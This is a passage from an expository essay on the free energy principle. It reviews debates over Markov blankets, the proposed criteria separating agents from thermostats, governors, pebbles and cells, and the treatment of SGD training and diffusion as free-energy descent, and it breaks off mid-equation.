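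They also raise the question of where the belief is in the later versions. The most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it can't carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. The actual internal state fluctuates around the most likely one and is, if anything, less informative. It is then unclear why one should attribute the belief to the inside at all. In a cell, there would be at least as much reason to attribute it to the membrane and the filaments beneath it.

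### What the reply concedes

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) reply that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They accept that missing links and conditional independence do not imply each other, and that early formulations did not make it explicit that the principle needs both. They call much of the critique understandable given that omission. To secure both, they rule out solenoidal coupling of external and sensory states with internal and active states. The counterexample with couplings of −⅔ has such coupling, so the principle does not cover it.

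This defence is consistent, but it narrows the claim. The 2013 paper seemed to imply that a certain pattern of connections would produce a blanket, and with it something like inference. The corrected principle covers only systems in which the pattern does produce a blanket, and how many such systems exist is then an open question.

On false beliefs, Friston and colleagues reply that the size of the divergence doesn't matter as long as it stays roughly constant, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its slopes. They grant that nothing guarantees this constancy. In the approximate case, they say, self-organisation can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". The reply preserves the equation of motion but undermines the hope that free energy descent would reveal an agent's beliefs, since a belief that always misplaced the external state by a thousand units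 would fit the equation as well as a correct one.

They also point out that the derivation concerns the most likely internal states rather than momentary ones, so they set aside the counterexamples to the 2013 lemma. Biehl and colleagues had already said that their disproof does not apply to the later versions, which they regard as a different proposal.

The simplest systems that qualify have no solenoidal coupling between any of the four groups of states. Biehl and colleagues prove that in such a system the groups form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal states. Sensory states then can't directly influence internal ones, which makes it odd to call them sensory. Friston and colleagues think this arrangement may be ubiquitous where parts affect only their neighbours, as in a simple cell.

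### Links that run in one direction

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera and colleagues ask how many systems qualify. They study linear systems in which all variables return to rest at the same rate and are weakly coupled. The weak coupling lets them expand H and Q as series and identify which terms are nonzero.

At the lowest order, every sparsely coupled system of this kind has a blanket. At the next order, with one variable in each group and unit noise, the entry that links outside and inside is

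H(η,μ) = −¼[C(η,s)C(μ,s) + C(η,a)C(μ,a)],

where C(η,s) is the strength with which s drives η. Each product is non-zero when a single blanket variable drives both sides, as the oven drives both loaves. The two products might cancel by luck. Otherwise the entry vanishes at this order only if no blanket variable drives both sides. One such arrangement is a ring of one-way links (outside to senses, senses to inside, inside to action, action to outside), and another is the chain.

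The solenoidal condition is harder to meet. At the lowest order, Q is half the difference between C and its transpose, so any link that is stronger in one direction than the other produces solenoidal coupling. Active states drive external states and sensory states drive internal states, but by definition there is no influence in the other direction. A system that meets the strict condition can't contain these one-way links. It must be a chain in which neighbouring groups push on each other equally in both directions, which is the same as the row of four beads apart from any circulation inside each group.

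Aguilera and colleagues argue that this excludes much of biology, because organisms rely on asymmetric exchange with their surroundings to regulate the flow of matter and energy and to keep the inside different from the outside. Their calculation covers only weakly coupled linear systems. They expect stronger or nonlinear coupling to make the problem worse, since it adds terms that would have to vanish, but they leave this to later work.

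The condition in the reply to Biehl and colleagues is looser, since it allows circulation between external and sensory states and between internal and active ones. This permits one-way links again, but only at exact strengths. Neither paper counts the constraints this imposes, but they can be counted in a simple case. With one variable in each group and equal noise, sparse coupling leaves 12 entries of J free, while the permitted forms of Q and H contain nine adjustable numbers. The 12 entries must therefore satisfy at least three equations, one of which requires s to drive a exactly as strongly as a drives s. A system with randomly chosen couplings would meet all these equations with probability zero.

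### Average motion and actual motion

Even where the conditions hold, the lemma describes the average flow over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a given state. Aguilera and colleagues point out that this average differs from the rate at which the most likely state moves, and that some presentations of the principle treat the two as the same.

In the three-bead example, when the middle bead is at b, the pulls on the inner bead cancel at its most likely position, b/2, so the average flow there is zero for every b. But b keeps jittering, and the most likely position moves with it. The slope of free energy at that position does not reflect this movement.

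Aguilera and colleagues simulated the comparison with two external variables, two internal variables, one sensory variable and one active variable, with random couplings of plus or minus 0.1. They added up the average flow over time and compared the result with the true most likely external state. Unlike the true state, the sum drifted like a random walk. The two curves still separated when they made the noise a hundred times smaller and removed the agent's influence on its environment, which ought to be the most favourable case.

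In some systems the average flow even points the wrong way, as the paper demonstrates with a two-variable spiral. The following numbers are an illustration of the same effect:

dη/dt = −η + 2b + noise

db/dt = −b − η + noise.

Without noise, every path spirals into zero. For a given b, however, the most likely value of η is b/5 and its average flow is 9b/5, which points away from zero. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the system was diverging. The strict conditions would exclude this example because there is solenoidal flow between η and b, but looser versions of the principle can't exclude it on those grounds.

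Friston and colleagues consider averaging unremarkable, since neuroscientists learn a great deal by averaging many recordings of the brain's response to the same stimulus. The comparison is fair up to a point, but such an average is of limited use in deciding whether a system pursued a goal on a particular occasion. To decide that for a frog that escapes from under an upturned jar, we need to know how it responded to the obstacles on the particular path it took.

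### Large systems and approximate blankets

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket and work out exactly when it produces one. If there is no solenoidal coupling between the external and sensory states and the internal and active ones, a sparsely coupled linear system has a blanket precisely when

Q(η,s)H(s,μ) = 0.

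When each group has many variables, this is a matrix product. Each entry is the sum of the term-by-term products of a row of Q and a column of H.

They argue that such products will usually vanish in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. Most entries of Q and H would then be zero, and two lists that are mostly zeros rarely have non-zero entries in the same place. Suppose each list has five non-zero entries in random positions. If the lists are 100 entries long, no non-zero entries line up about 77 per cent of the time, and if they are 1,000 long, about 97.5 per cent of the time. On this view, the small systems that Aguilera and colleagues study are a poor guide to organisms, which have enormous numbers of parts.

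The argument assumes that H is mostly zeros, but a zero in H is a conditional independence, so the premise already contains much of the conclusion. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that the answer depends on prior assumptions about real systems and leave the check to future work. The probability also applies to one pair of variables at a time, while an exact blanket requires every pair to meet the condition. With a thousand internal and a thousand external variables, an overlap rate of 2.5 per cent leaves about 25,000 pairs that might still be dependent. Enlarging the system also does not weaken an existing dependence, so the two loaves remain correlated at 0.2 however many other things are in the kitchen.

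For nonlinear systems, where Q can vary from state to state, Heins and Da Costa add a locality requirement that the solenoidal coupling between two variables depend only on those two. If it also depends on a third variable, sparse coupling can fail to give independence unless the extra terms cancel. They suggest that neighbouring particles, or animals in a group, may meet this requirement.

Another option is to require only a weaker, approximate blanket. Sakthivadivel does this for large, sparse systems in *Weak Markov blankets in high-dimensional, sparsely-coupled random dynamical systems* (2022). This standard is sensible for biology, where hardly anything is exactly independent of anything else. It also makes having a blanket a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much dependence is too much.

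### A thermometer and a steam-engine governor

Although the strict conditions leave out systems that act, the looser descriptions include systems that hardly act at all. Friston and colleagues give the example of a mercury thermometer in their reply. The room's temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, its volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Someone who knows the volume learns nothing more about the height from the room's temperature. Each expected height corresponds to a distribution over room temperatures, which serves as the belief. They write that one can therefore regard the thermometer either as a physical system that responds to heat or as one that infers how warm the room is.

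The "active" state of a thermometer has almost no effect on the room, and a thermometer doesn't keep anything at a steady temperature. There is less reason to say that a thermometer has a goal than that a thermostat does, yet the same vocabulary fits both.

The governor of a steam engine keeps the engine's speed steady. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens. Philosophers have often used the governor as an example of control without an inner model. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020), Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg nevertheless recast it as active inference, giving it a generative model of the engine.

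A stripped-down governor, simpler than theirs, is enough to show how such a rewriting works. Let w be the engine's speed above the desired speed, and θ the angle of the arms above the position they take at that speed. In suitable units,

dθ/dt = w − θ

dw/dt = −θ + changes in load.

Spinning raises the arms and their weight lowers them, and raised arms slow the engine. Now pick any number c between 0 and 1, call μ = cθ the governor's belief about w, and define a free energy (leaving out constants):

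F = ½[c(w − μ)² + (1 − c)μ²].

The first term is a prediction error, the gap between the actual speed and the believed speed. The second is the gap between the believed speed and the desired speed, which now serves as the governor's "expectation". The weights c and 1 − c represent confidence in the senses and in the expectation. The negative derivative of F with respect to μ is cw − μ, which equals dμ/dt, so in this description the movement of the arms is perception.

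The valve supplies the action. Once the arms have caught up with the engine, θ equals w and

F = ½c(1 − c)w².

Slowing a fast engine or speeding up a slow one therefore lowers the free energy, and the linkage does both. (While the arms lag behind, the linkage can briefly push the other way.)

The device has not changed, and the two original equations still predict everything the governor does. Every value of c gives the same motion, so the governor does not determine which value to use. Suppose the engine settles at ten revolutions per minute too fast. With c = 0.5, the description assigns the governor a belief that the engine is five too fast, and with c = 0.9, a belief that it is nine too fast. At c = 1, the expectation disappears, and the arms simply measure the engine's speed as the mercury measures the room's temperature. The describer's choice of c therefore determines whether the governor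 counts as expecting a certain speed or only measuring the actual one.

Baltieri and colleagues likewise treat the generative model as part of an observer's description, not as something inside the governor. They also worry that a scheme that fits almost any system may explain little about cognition in particular. Their example shows that successfully describing a system in terms of prediction error is poor evidence that it has a generative model, though it doesn't show that organisms lack one.

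### Strict conditions and loose ones

These examples put the principle in a dilemma. Its strict conditions require an exact blanket with no solenoidal coupling across it. The passive row of beads meets them. A bacterium probably doesn't, because it senses through its receptors and moves with its flagella, and influence doesn't run equally in both directions through either. The governor fails for the same reason, since the engine's speed moves the arms directly but the arms change the speed only through the valve. The strict conditions therefore draw a line between symmetric and asymmetric exchange, with the beads on one side and the bacterium and the governor together on the other.

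The loose conditions accept approximate blankets, or describe whole paths instead of momentary states. The path version handles the loaves, since someone who knows the oven's entire history learns nothing about one loaf from the other. This independence requires only sparse coupling and independent noise, so living things can satisfy the condition much more easily. But the governor has sparse coupling too. The load affects only the speed, the speed moves the arms, the arms move the valve, and the valve changes the speed. The arms may record too little of the blanket to encode a belief in the technical sense, but a governor with more moving parts could record more. Each change that allows the bacterium to qualify seems to allow a regulator to qualify as well, and the pebble, with its stable edge, comes close.

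In *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), Raja and colleagues pressed the worry that the free energy principle applies too widely. The title of a published comment on it, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), alludes to the saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Both sides can agree that if the principle holds, very simple things can be described as making inferences. A critic who finds that absurd gives up the principle, while a defender accepts the consequence. For a defender who regards the principle as a modelling method, wide coverage is not a problem, since Newtonian mechanics also applies to both pebbles and people. But nobody uses Newtonian mechanics to tell pebbles from people, and a defender who wants to make that distinction with the free energy principle has to find a further difference among the systems it covers.

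## Divisions between agents and other systems drawn inside the free energy principle

Supporters of the free energy principle know that it covers pebbles, and several have proposed further conditions that agents meet and pebbles don't. One proposed condition depends on how a thing's parts influence each other and how much noise disturbs them. Others depend on how far ahead the thing's generative model predicts, or on whether the thing keeps itself in existence. We can test each proposal on the cases from the start: the pebble, the cooling tea, the person who plans, the thermostat, the training run, natural selection and the bacterium.

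### Inert, active, conservative and strange particles

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues sort particles by features of their equations of motion:

- An inert particle has no active states, and an active particle has some.
- In a dissipative particle, random fluctuations disturb the sensory, active or internal states. A conservative particle is an active one in which these fluctuations have shrunk almost to nothing, so that it follows its path of least action.
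- A strange particle is a conservative one whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. What it does reaches its inside only through its surroundings or its senses.

In a strange particle, the internal path encodes a belief about the active path as well as the external one. Friston and colleagues think that having beliefs about its own actions gives the particle a kind of agency.

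They say that distinguishing inert from active particles keeps the principle from implying panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. An observer could have evidence that the inside of a particle infers anything only if the particle has active states, and their example of an inert particle is the interior of a black hole. The distinction excludes very little else. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, point out that a pebble gives off heat and affects how its neighbours on the beach move. A pebble therefore has active states too.

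### Expected free energy and a weathervane

More depends on the line between dissipative and conservative particles, because Friston and colleagues derive expected free energy from it. Let α stand for the path of a particle's active and internal states together. By the rules of probability, any external path η and sensory path s that can accompany α satisfy

−ln p(α) = ln p(η | α) − ln p(η, s) + ln p(s | η, α) − ln p(α | η, s).

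If the particle has no noise of its own, η and s together fix α, and η and α together fix s. When the possible paths can be counted, the last two probabilities are both one and their logarithms vanish. (For continuous paths, the two terms cancel on average.) The average of what remains, over the external and sensory paths that go with α, is the expected free energy. It can be rearranged as

−ln p(α) = expected cost − expected information gain.

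The likeliest paths of a conservative particle combine low expected cost with high expected information gain. The expected cost is the average surprisal of the sensory path, and the expected information gain is how much, on average, the sensory path narrows down the external path. Friston and colleagues conclude that such a particle looks purposeful, since it seems to seek the sensations it prefers while resolving uncertainty about their causes.

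A weathervane also fits this description. It deflects a little air, so it has active states. Suppose eight wind patterns are equally likely over the next hour, and they produce four different pressures on the vane, with two patterns for each pressure. Three of the pressures turn the vane west and the fourth turns it east. Each pressure has a probability of one in four, so the expected cost is ln 4, or 1.39, whichever way the vane turns. If it turns west, the pressure narrows six possible winds to two, a gain of ln 3, or 1.10. If it turns east, only two winds are possible and both produce the same pressure, so the gain is zero. The expected free energy is therefore 0.29 for west and 1.39 for east. These values correspond to probabilities of three quarters and one quarter, which match the vane's actual chances of turning west and east.

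The vane goes west because the wind usually pushes it that way, although one could say that it prefers west because it learns more there. In this derivation, low expected free energy means high probability. A preferred sensation is defined as a frequent one, so someone in constant pain would count as preferring pain.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, derive the same quantity for future actions, given what an agent has sensed and done so far. They argue that people differ from small particles because people are large enough to obey classical mechanics. A person's response is then deterministic given a detailed enough description of the environment, and they call any such agent precise. They say their account describes large biological agents, but their definition of precision doesn't mention biology, and a weathervane also meets it.

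Friston and colleagues acknowledge that one could count all macroscopic particles as conservative, because random fluctuations average out in large things. Both a pebble and a person would then be conservative. A bacterium probably would not, since it is small enough for collisions with water molecules to turn it off course. The distinction is also a matter of degree, because the noise never quite disappears, and it depends partly on how the particle is described. In a footnote, Friston and colleagues suggest that a particle with noisy senses might be redescribed as conservative by treating the noise as a rapidly changing external state.

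They also claim that conservative particles break the symmetry between a particle and its surroundings. Under that symmetry, a pond could be said to hold beliefs about the bacterium in it. They argue that in a noisy world, a conservative particle will look purposeful and its surroundings will not. But this difference comes entirely from which side has the noise. By this argument, a pebble in a turbulent river would look purposeful and the river would not. If a laboratory held the temperature and chemistry of a bacterium's dish almost perfectly steady, it seems that the dish, rather than the bacterium, would look purposeful.

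### A thermostat that qualifies as strange

Friston and colleagues themselves compare the behaviour of conservative particles to that of a thermostat, and they reserve agency for strange particles. However, a thermostat's heater normally reaches its switch only by warming the room, which is how a strange particle is wired. To check the other conditions, consider a thermostat that adjusts its heater smoothly. Let η be the temperature of the room, s the temperature of the sensor, μ the controller's reading and a the heater's output, each measured from its usual level. In convenient units,

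dη/dt = −η + a + draughts

ds/dt = −s + η

dμ/dt = −μ + s

da/dt = −a − 3μ.

The heater's output does not appear in the equation for the controller's reading, so the device has the required wiring. Only the draughts are random, and they act on the room rather than on the device, so the device is conservative. It also regulates the temperature. A steady draught that would cool the room by 4 degrees with the heater at its usual level cools it by only 1.

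The definition also requires different sensory paths to lead to different internal paths, because otherwise the internal path could not encode the belief the theory assigns to it. An ordinary on-off thermostat fails this condition, since its switch stays in the same position at every temperature above the threshold. The smooth thermostat meets it, because s = μ + dμ/dt, so a record of the reading determines the sensor's temperature at every moment. The smooth thermostat is therefore a strange particle under the published definition.

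The same thermostat with its heater connected the wrong way round is also a strange particle. Replacing −3μ with +0.5μ makes the heater turn up when the room is warm and down when it is cold. The links are the same, there is still no noise inside the device, and the reading still determines the sensor's temperature. The system still settles down, but the draught that would have cooled the room by 4 degrees without the heater now cools it by 8. The definition of a strange particle does not require its actions to make up for disturbances, which was one of Nagel's two marks of a goal-directed system.

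The belief about action is also weaker than it sounds. Because a strange particle is conservative, its sensory path fixes its active path. Given everything it senses, its belief about what it does puts all the probability on what it actually does, leaving it no alternatives to choose between. Alternatives appear only when part of the sensory path is still to come. Friston and colleagues rely on this when they simulate agents. In one simulation, an agent must work out whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated, and it chooses each of eight eye movements by its expected free energy. This is a case of planning because the simulation explicitly scores future eye movements, which the thermostat does not do even though it is a strange particle.

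Friston and colleagues don't claim that strange particles understand their own agency. They imagine a fish that seems to an observer to be searching for food. From the fish's point of view, the water carries it along and delivers food to its mouth. To recognise that it causes its own movements, an agent would need a deeper model that includes beliefs about how uncertain its own beliefs are.

The wiring condition nevertheless classifies some cases correctly. Van Es and Kirchhoff suggest treating a pebble's surface molecules as its sensory states, the next layer as its active states and the rest as its internal states. Heat passes directly between the active and internal states, so the pebble is not strange. Tea divided into layers is not strange for the same reason. A thermostat, a steam-engine governor and a person who plans all act on themselves through the world. A bacterium roughly does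 too, though its noise may disqualify it.

This difference is real, and engineers already call it feedback. Once someone has decided which parts of a system are internal and which are active, the system either has feedback wiring or lacks it. Free energy plays no part in that decision and only describes the system afterwards. Even with this distinction, Friston and colleagues treat sentience as a matter of degree. They say that, from the perspective of something with a richer model, such as a person, a thermostat with a single degree of freedom could show only a weak form of sentience.

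### Looking ahead

In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished individuals that follow a program, such as a migrating bird, from historical processes, such as evolution. He thought only the individuals could act purposefully. He later added a separate class for processes whose end point follows from the laws of nature, such as the cooling of a hot object.

Some supporters of the free energy principle have restated Mayr's distinction in terms of temporal depth, which is how far ahead a generative model predicts the consequences of possible actions. On this view, cooling tea and natural selection minimise free energy only in the moment, while a person who plans also minimises expected free energy. She might take a small sip to check whether her tea is too hot, or add milk first because she foresees burning her tongue.

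Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, draw a similar line between mere and adaptive active inference. Their example of mere active inference is two pendulums hanging from a movable beam. Each pendulum shakes the other through the beam until the two swing in step. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a Markov blanket. Each pendulum can be said to infer the other, because someone who knew how one was moving could infer how the other was moving. But the pendulums cannot change how they are coupled. If they could jump from beam to beam, and searched for beams whose slight movements revealed other pendulums, they would be engaged in adaptive active inference. This would require a generative model of what each jump might lead to.

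A simulation by Da Costa and colleagues shows the benefit of looking ahead. An agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze and may make two moves. One of the upper arms pays 1,000 dollars for each step spent there and the other costs 1,000. The agent does not know which is which, but a cue at the bottom of the maze reveals it. An agent that minimises expected free energy goes to the cue first and then to the arm that pays, so it always finishes with 1,000 dollars. An agent that maximises expected reward picks its first move at random, because every first move has an expected reward of zero. It sometimes stays in the middle, where it learns nothing.

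The comparison agent, however, scores only its next move. If it added up the rewards from both moves, it would find that staying in the middle and then guessing earns nothing on average, while leaving earns 1,000 dollars. It would leave even if it placed no value on information for its own sake, and a dislike of losses would then be enough to send it to the cue. Da Costa and colleagues show that a penalty of one dollar for the middle, and one extra dollar on the loss, makes the reward-maximiser behave exactly like the free energy agent. They object that such adjustments are arbitrary and hard to get right in complex environments. This is a reasonable point about engineering, but the main difference between the agents is still how many moves ahead they look.

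### Whether curiosity follows from free energy

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that planning is not simply the minimisation of variational free energy extended into the future. If it were, the free energy principle itself would explain why planners seek information.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. An agent can look at one of two lamps, each equally likely to be red or green. The first lamp's colour reveals which box holds the prize, and the second lamp's colour is unrelated to it. The agent has no preference between the colours, so either one has a surprisal of ln 2, or about 0.69. After looking, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and its variational free energy then equals the surprisal of the colour it saw. That is about 0.69 for both lamps, so an agent that minimised its future variational free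 energy would have no reason to choose the useful lamp.

Expected free energy is lower for the useful lamp because it compares the future observation with the belief the agent held before looking. This subtracts the expected information gain, which is 0.69 for the first lamp and zero for the second, so the scores become 0 and 0.69. The preference for information therefore comes from how expected free energy is defined, not from averaging variational free energy over the future.

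The path-based derivation gives another justification for expected free energy, but it applies equally to the weathervane. When Friston and colleagues model an agent that plans, they include expected free energy in its generative model as a prior belief about how it acts. Kirchhoff and colleagues likewise say that active inference assumes this prior. An agent built on that assumption will be curious, but the assumption is what separates it from other systems that minimise variational free energy.

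### Memory, and whose model it is

Kirchhoff and colleagues also describe the distinction in terms of memory. They say that pendulums behave as Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state, while living things have dependencies that span several timescales.

But whether a process is Markovian depends on what one includes in its state. A photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing does not show which way it will go next, so a record of positions alone is not Markovian, but a record that also includes velocity is. Likewise, a planner's memories and plans are present states of her brain, and once they are included, her next move does not depend further on the past. It does not depend on the future either, since she acts on her present expectations of it. The theory starts from an equation in which the flow depends only on the present state, so at that level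 the planner and her tea are both Markovian.

Defenders can reply that she differs from the tea because her present states represent possible futures that depend on what she does. This is a better criterion, but it depends entirely on the generative model, which may belong to the person describing the system.

Consider a heater that, every hour, makes a correction equal to half the room's current deviation from 20 degrees. At least three descriptions fit it:

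- It follows a fixed rule and has no model of the future.
- It looks one hour ahead, and minimises the square of the next deviation plus the square of the correction.
- It looks ahead without limit, and minimises the long-run average of the squared deviation plus twice the squared correction.

If unpredictable draughts simply add to the deviation, all three produce the same behaviour. The heater's temporal depth could be zero, one hour or infinite, depending on the description one prefers. Friston and colleagues mention a general result of this type, the complete class theorem, which implies that for any combination of behaviour and preferences, there are prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. They also think that nobody can check such a description against the hidden internal dynamics.

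That may be too pessimistic. A planner who learned the house would be empty tomorrow would turn the heating down, while a heater with a fixed rule would carry on as before. Temporal depth can therefore affect behaviour, but one has to change the circumstances to see the effect.

If we go by what a system actually computes, temporal depth correctly classifies the pebble and the tea as non-agents and the planner as an agent. It also excludes the thermostat, and it excludes natural selection and the training run if they respond only to present conditions. A trained network could count as an agent or not, depending on what it had learned to do.

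Supporters disagree about the bacterium. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that every biological system must have a generative model with temporal depth. Friston and colleagues use chemotaxis, the movement of cells along chemical gradients, as an example of a short-sighted and largely reflexive response. One of Kirchhoff and colleagues' examples also counts against their claim. They imagine an animal that can't swim standing on a riverbank, and say it needs a model of the future to assess what would happen if it went in. But they also suggest that natural selection could give later generations a prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water. An animal with that belief could avoid rivers without assessing what would happen if it went in.

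Temporal depth also comes in degrees. Friston and colleagues say they are deliberately vague about how far ahead expected free energy applies, so that it can cover anything from reflexes to curiosity. The most important difference is whether a system compares possible actions by their consequences at all. This condition concerns how the system works, and an agent could meet it by maximising reward without ever calculating a free energy.

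### Pebbles, cells and flames

Kirchhoff and colleagues end their account of adaptive active inference with the odd suggestion that an adaptive system ultimately aims to make its world so predictable that it no longer has to look ahead. It would then be like one of the pendulums. Their example is the sea squirt, which is said to eat its own brain once it has found a place to attach itself. A settled sea squirt may no longer plan, but unlike a pendulum, it still has to feed and repair itself.

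Van Es and Kirchhoff build their answer to the pebble problem on this difference. They call the earlier criterion, the ability to change how one is coupled to the environment, only a contingent feature of autonomous systems. They also reject two other ways of separating pebbles from organisms within the principle:

- One could measure how much a system's internal states vary. A single pebble varies very little, but a shingle beach contains a great many pebbles that respond differently to heat and waves. A large enough beach might vary as much as a bacterium, so this measure gives only a difference of degree.
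- One could require a steady state far from equilibrium. But organisms stay in a steady state only approximately or for a limited time. A butterfly that has just left its cocoon is in a very different state from before.

They instead take two conditions from enactivism, an approach in philosophy and cognitive science that ties the mind closely to life. The first, operational closure, holds when each process in a network helps to keep at least one other going and depends on at least one other. The second, precariousness, holds when each process would stop without the processes that support it.

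A cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange supplies the metabolism and helps maintain the membrane. A pebble on a beach also depends on processes, but they don't form a loop. Flowing water carries the pebble along, and other stones wear it down on the way. This wear does not keep the water flowing, supply the other stones or move the pebble.

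This puts the pebble and the tea on one side, and the bacterium and the person on the other. Van Es and Kirchhoff want a difference in kind, and their proposal comes closer to one than the others do, since a network either contains such a loop or doesn't. But whether it does depends on what counts as a process. In a cold house, an on-off thermostat starts the heater, the heater warms the room, the warm room opens the switch, and the cooling room closes it again. The cycle would stop if any of these stages did. A definition that excludes the thermostat would have to require the loop to produce its parts as well as keep them moving, since the heater does not make the switch.

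A candle flame is harder to exclude. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces the heat. Each process depends on the others, and a puff of air can end them all. A defender could also require the network to build its own boundary, as a cell builds its membrane. That would probably rule out the flame, but only by making the criterion a closer description of cells.

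Van Es and Kirchhoff set out to distinguish the living from the non-living, so even a version of their test that did this perfectly would not settle which systems are goal-directed agents. A machine that planned its route through a building would fail the test if someone else built and repaired it, while a person in a deep sleep would pass.

The free energy principle also adds little to the sorting of agents from other systems. Van Es and Kirchhoff hope to express operational closure as a network of systems with Markov blankets that enable one another. But a Markov blanket describes only statistical independence, so they have to establish separately whether one process causes another to keep going. They do this for the cell and the pebble by listing the processes and asking which would stop without which others.

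## Learning and natural selection as free-energy descent

Neural network training and natural selection are the gradient-descending processes that most resemble agents, because each produces something finely adjusted to a task. Both descend a free energy, and the proofs of this don't require a Markov blanket, which is a boundary between an inside and an outside. The two processes therefore show what free-energy descent consists of without such a boundary.

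### How a spread of possibilities descends

A single marble in honey on a trembling table sometimes moves uphill, because the kicks push it there. The distribution of many such marbles behaves more regularly. In *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker–Planck Equation* (1998), the mathematicians Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto studied reversible diffusions, which look the same played forwards and backwards once they have settled. Let L be the height of the landscape and T the strength of the noise, equal in every direction. For any density p, define

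F[p] = E[L] − T·H[p].

E[L] is the average height, and H[p] is the entropy, which grows as p spreads out. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto proved that the density follows the steepest descent of F. "Steepest" requires a measure of distance between densities, and they used the cost of moving probability from place to place. Over a short time τ, the new density is approximately the one that minimises

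F[p] + W²/(2τ),

where W² is the smallest average squared distance that the probability must travel from the old density to the new one. The first term favours a low free energy and the second penalises large moves. As τ shrinks, the sequence of densities approaches the exact solution of the Fokker–Planck equation.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, apply this result to training neural networks. The marble's position becomes the network's weights θ, and the height becomes the loss L, the network's error on its examples.

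A network with one weight θ, loss L = 2θ² and noise T = 0.5 gives a simple example. Many copies of it start from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average loss is 2 and their entropy is 1.42, so the free energy is F = 2 − 0.5 × 1.42 = 1.29. The slope of the loss pulls the copies together and the noise spreads them apart, and these effects balance when the variance is 0.125. The average loss is then 0.25, the entropy is 0.38 and F is 0.06. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the starting density from the stationary one is 2.46, and T times this is 1.23, which equals the drop in F. The same relation holds for any starting density, so the excess of F over its minimum measures how far the copies are from settling.

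The theorem is easy to check here because the cheapest way to turn one of these normal densities into another is to stretch or squeeze it. The distance W is then the difference between their standard deviations. Writing σ for the standard deviation, F equals 2σ² − ½ ln σ plus a constant, and the diffusion gives

dσ/dt = −4σ + 1/(2σ) = −dF/dσ.

The spread of the copies moves down the slope of F just as a marble moves down the side of a bowl.

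Lowering F does not always reduce the loss. If the copies start close to the best weight, with a variance of 0.01, the average loss rises from 0.02 to 0.25 while F falls from 0.46 to 0.06. Someone who thought the run's goal was a low loss would have to say it was failing, even though its free energy fell the whole time.

### Spreads and beliefs

This free energy concerns the spread of the process's own parameters, whereas the free energy principle concerns beliefs about something outside the system. This difference looks like a promising boundary, since a marble's scatter around the bottom of a bowl doesn't represent anything.

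The two quantities can coincide, however. Gottwald and Braun distinguish a free energy that trades average cost against entropy from one that measures how well a belief fits a model, and they show that the formulas match when the costs are negative log probabilities. Suppose someone with no prior opinion about a room's temperature reads eight thermometers there. Each has an error variance of one square degree, and the readings average 20 degrees. The person's posterior for the temperature's distance from 20 is then normal, with mean zero and variance 1/8. This is the stationary density from the worked case, so F/T is, up to a constant, the variational free energy of a belief about the room's temperature.

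A marble in a bowl of the right shape would have this spread by accident, while a program that computed its loss from the thermometers would have it because of the room. If the readings averaged 21, the centre of the program's distribution would move to 21, so the distribution would carry information about the room as well as describe the program's own parameter. Warming the room would reveal this difference between the program and the marble. But a mercury thermometer also responds to the room, so the difference doesn't separate agents from other processes.

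The distributions also differ in where they exist. The program's parameter has only one value at any moment, so its distribution appears only across many copies or over a long run. In the free energy lemma, a single internal state encodes a whole belief, but this is true even of the bead on a spring. A boundary based on this difference would classify the bead as an agent, but not the training run or the marble.

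### Training as approximate inference

Engineers usually estimate the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples instead of computing it on all of them. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its sampling error supplies the noise. A setting called the learning rate scales each step. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) asked how closely SGD with a constant learning rate can reproduce the posterior over a model's weights.

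They make four assumptions: the noise is normally distributed, its covariance is roughly constant near the best weights, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is shaped like a bowl there. SGD then approaches the best weights and wanders around them with a normal distribution. The variance of this distribution grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. For batches of S examples out of N, the learning rate that brings it closest to the posterior is

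(2S/N) ÷ (average noise variance per weight).

With one weight, this gives the posterior exactly. With several weights, a single learning rate usually can't suit all of them. Suppose the loss is equally curved in two directions, but the noise has variance 1 in one and 9 in the other. At the best learning rate, the weights' variance is 0.2 times the posterior's in the first direction and 1.8 times in the second. Mandt and colleagues prove that rescaling the steps to compensate for the noise makes the match exact.

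The quality of the inference therefore depends on the engineer's settings. Doubling the learning rate doubles the variance of the weights, even though the evidence hasn't changed and a Bayesian would be no less certain than before. As with the steam-engine governor, we can describe the motion as inference, but any belief we infer from it partly reflects the engineer's settings as well as the evidence.

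Chaudhari and Soatto analyse SGD without this rescaling. They define a potential, Φ, as −T times the logarithm of the stationary density, and prove that SGD descends the average of Φ, minus T times the entropy. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the networks they measured, the noise was confined to 0.3 to 2 per cent of the available directions. SGD therefore descends a free energy, but generally not the one built from the loss the engineer chose. Because Φ is defined from the stationary density, the result is nearly universal, like the descent of surprisal.

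Uneven noise also makes the weights circulate. Take two weights with the loss

L = θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₁θ₂,

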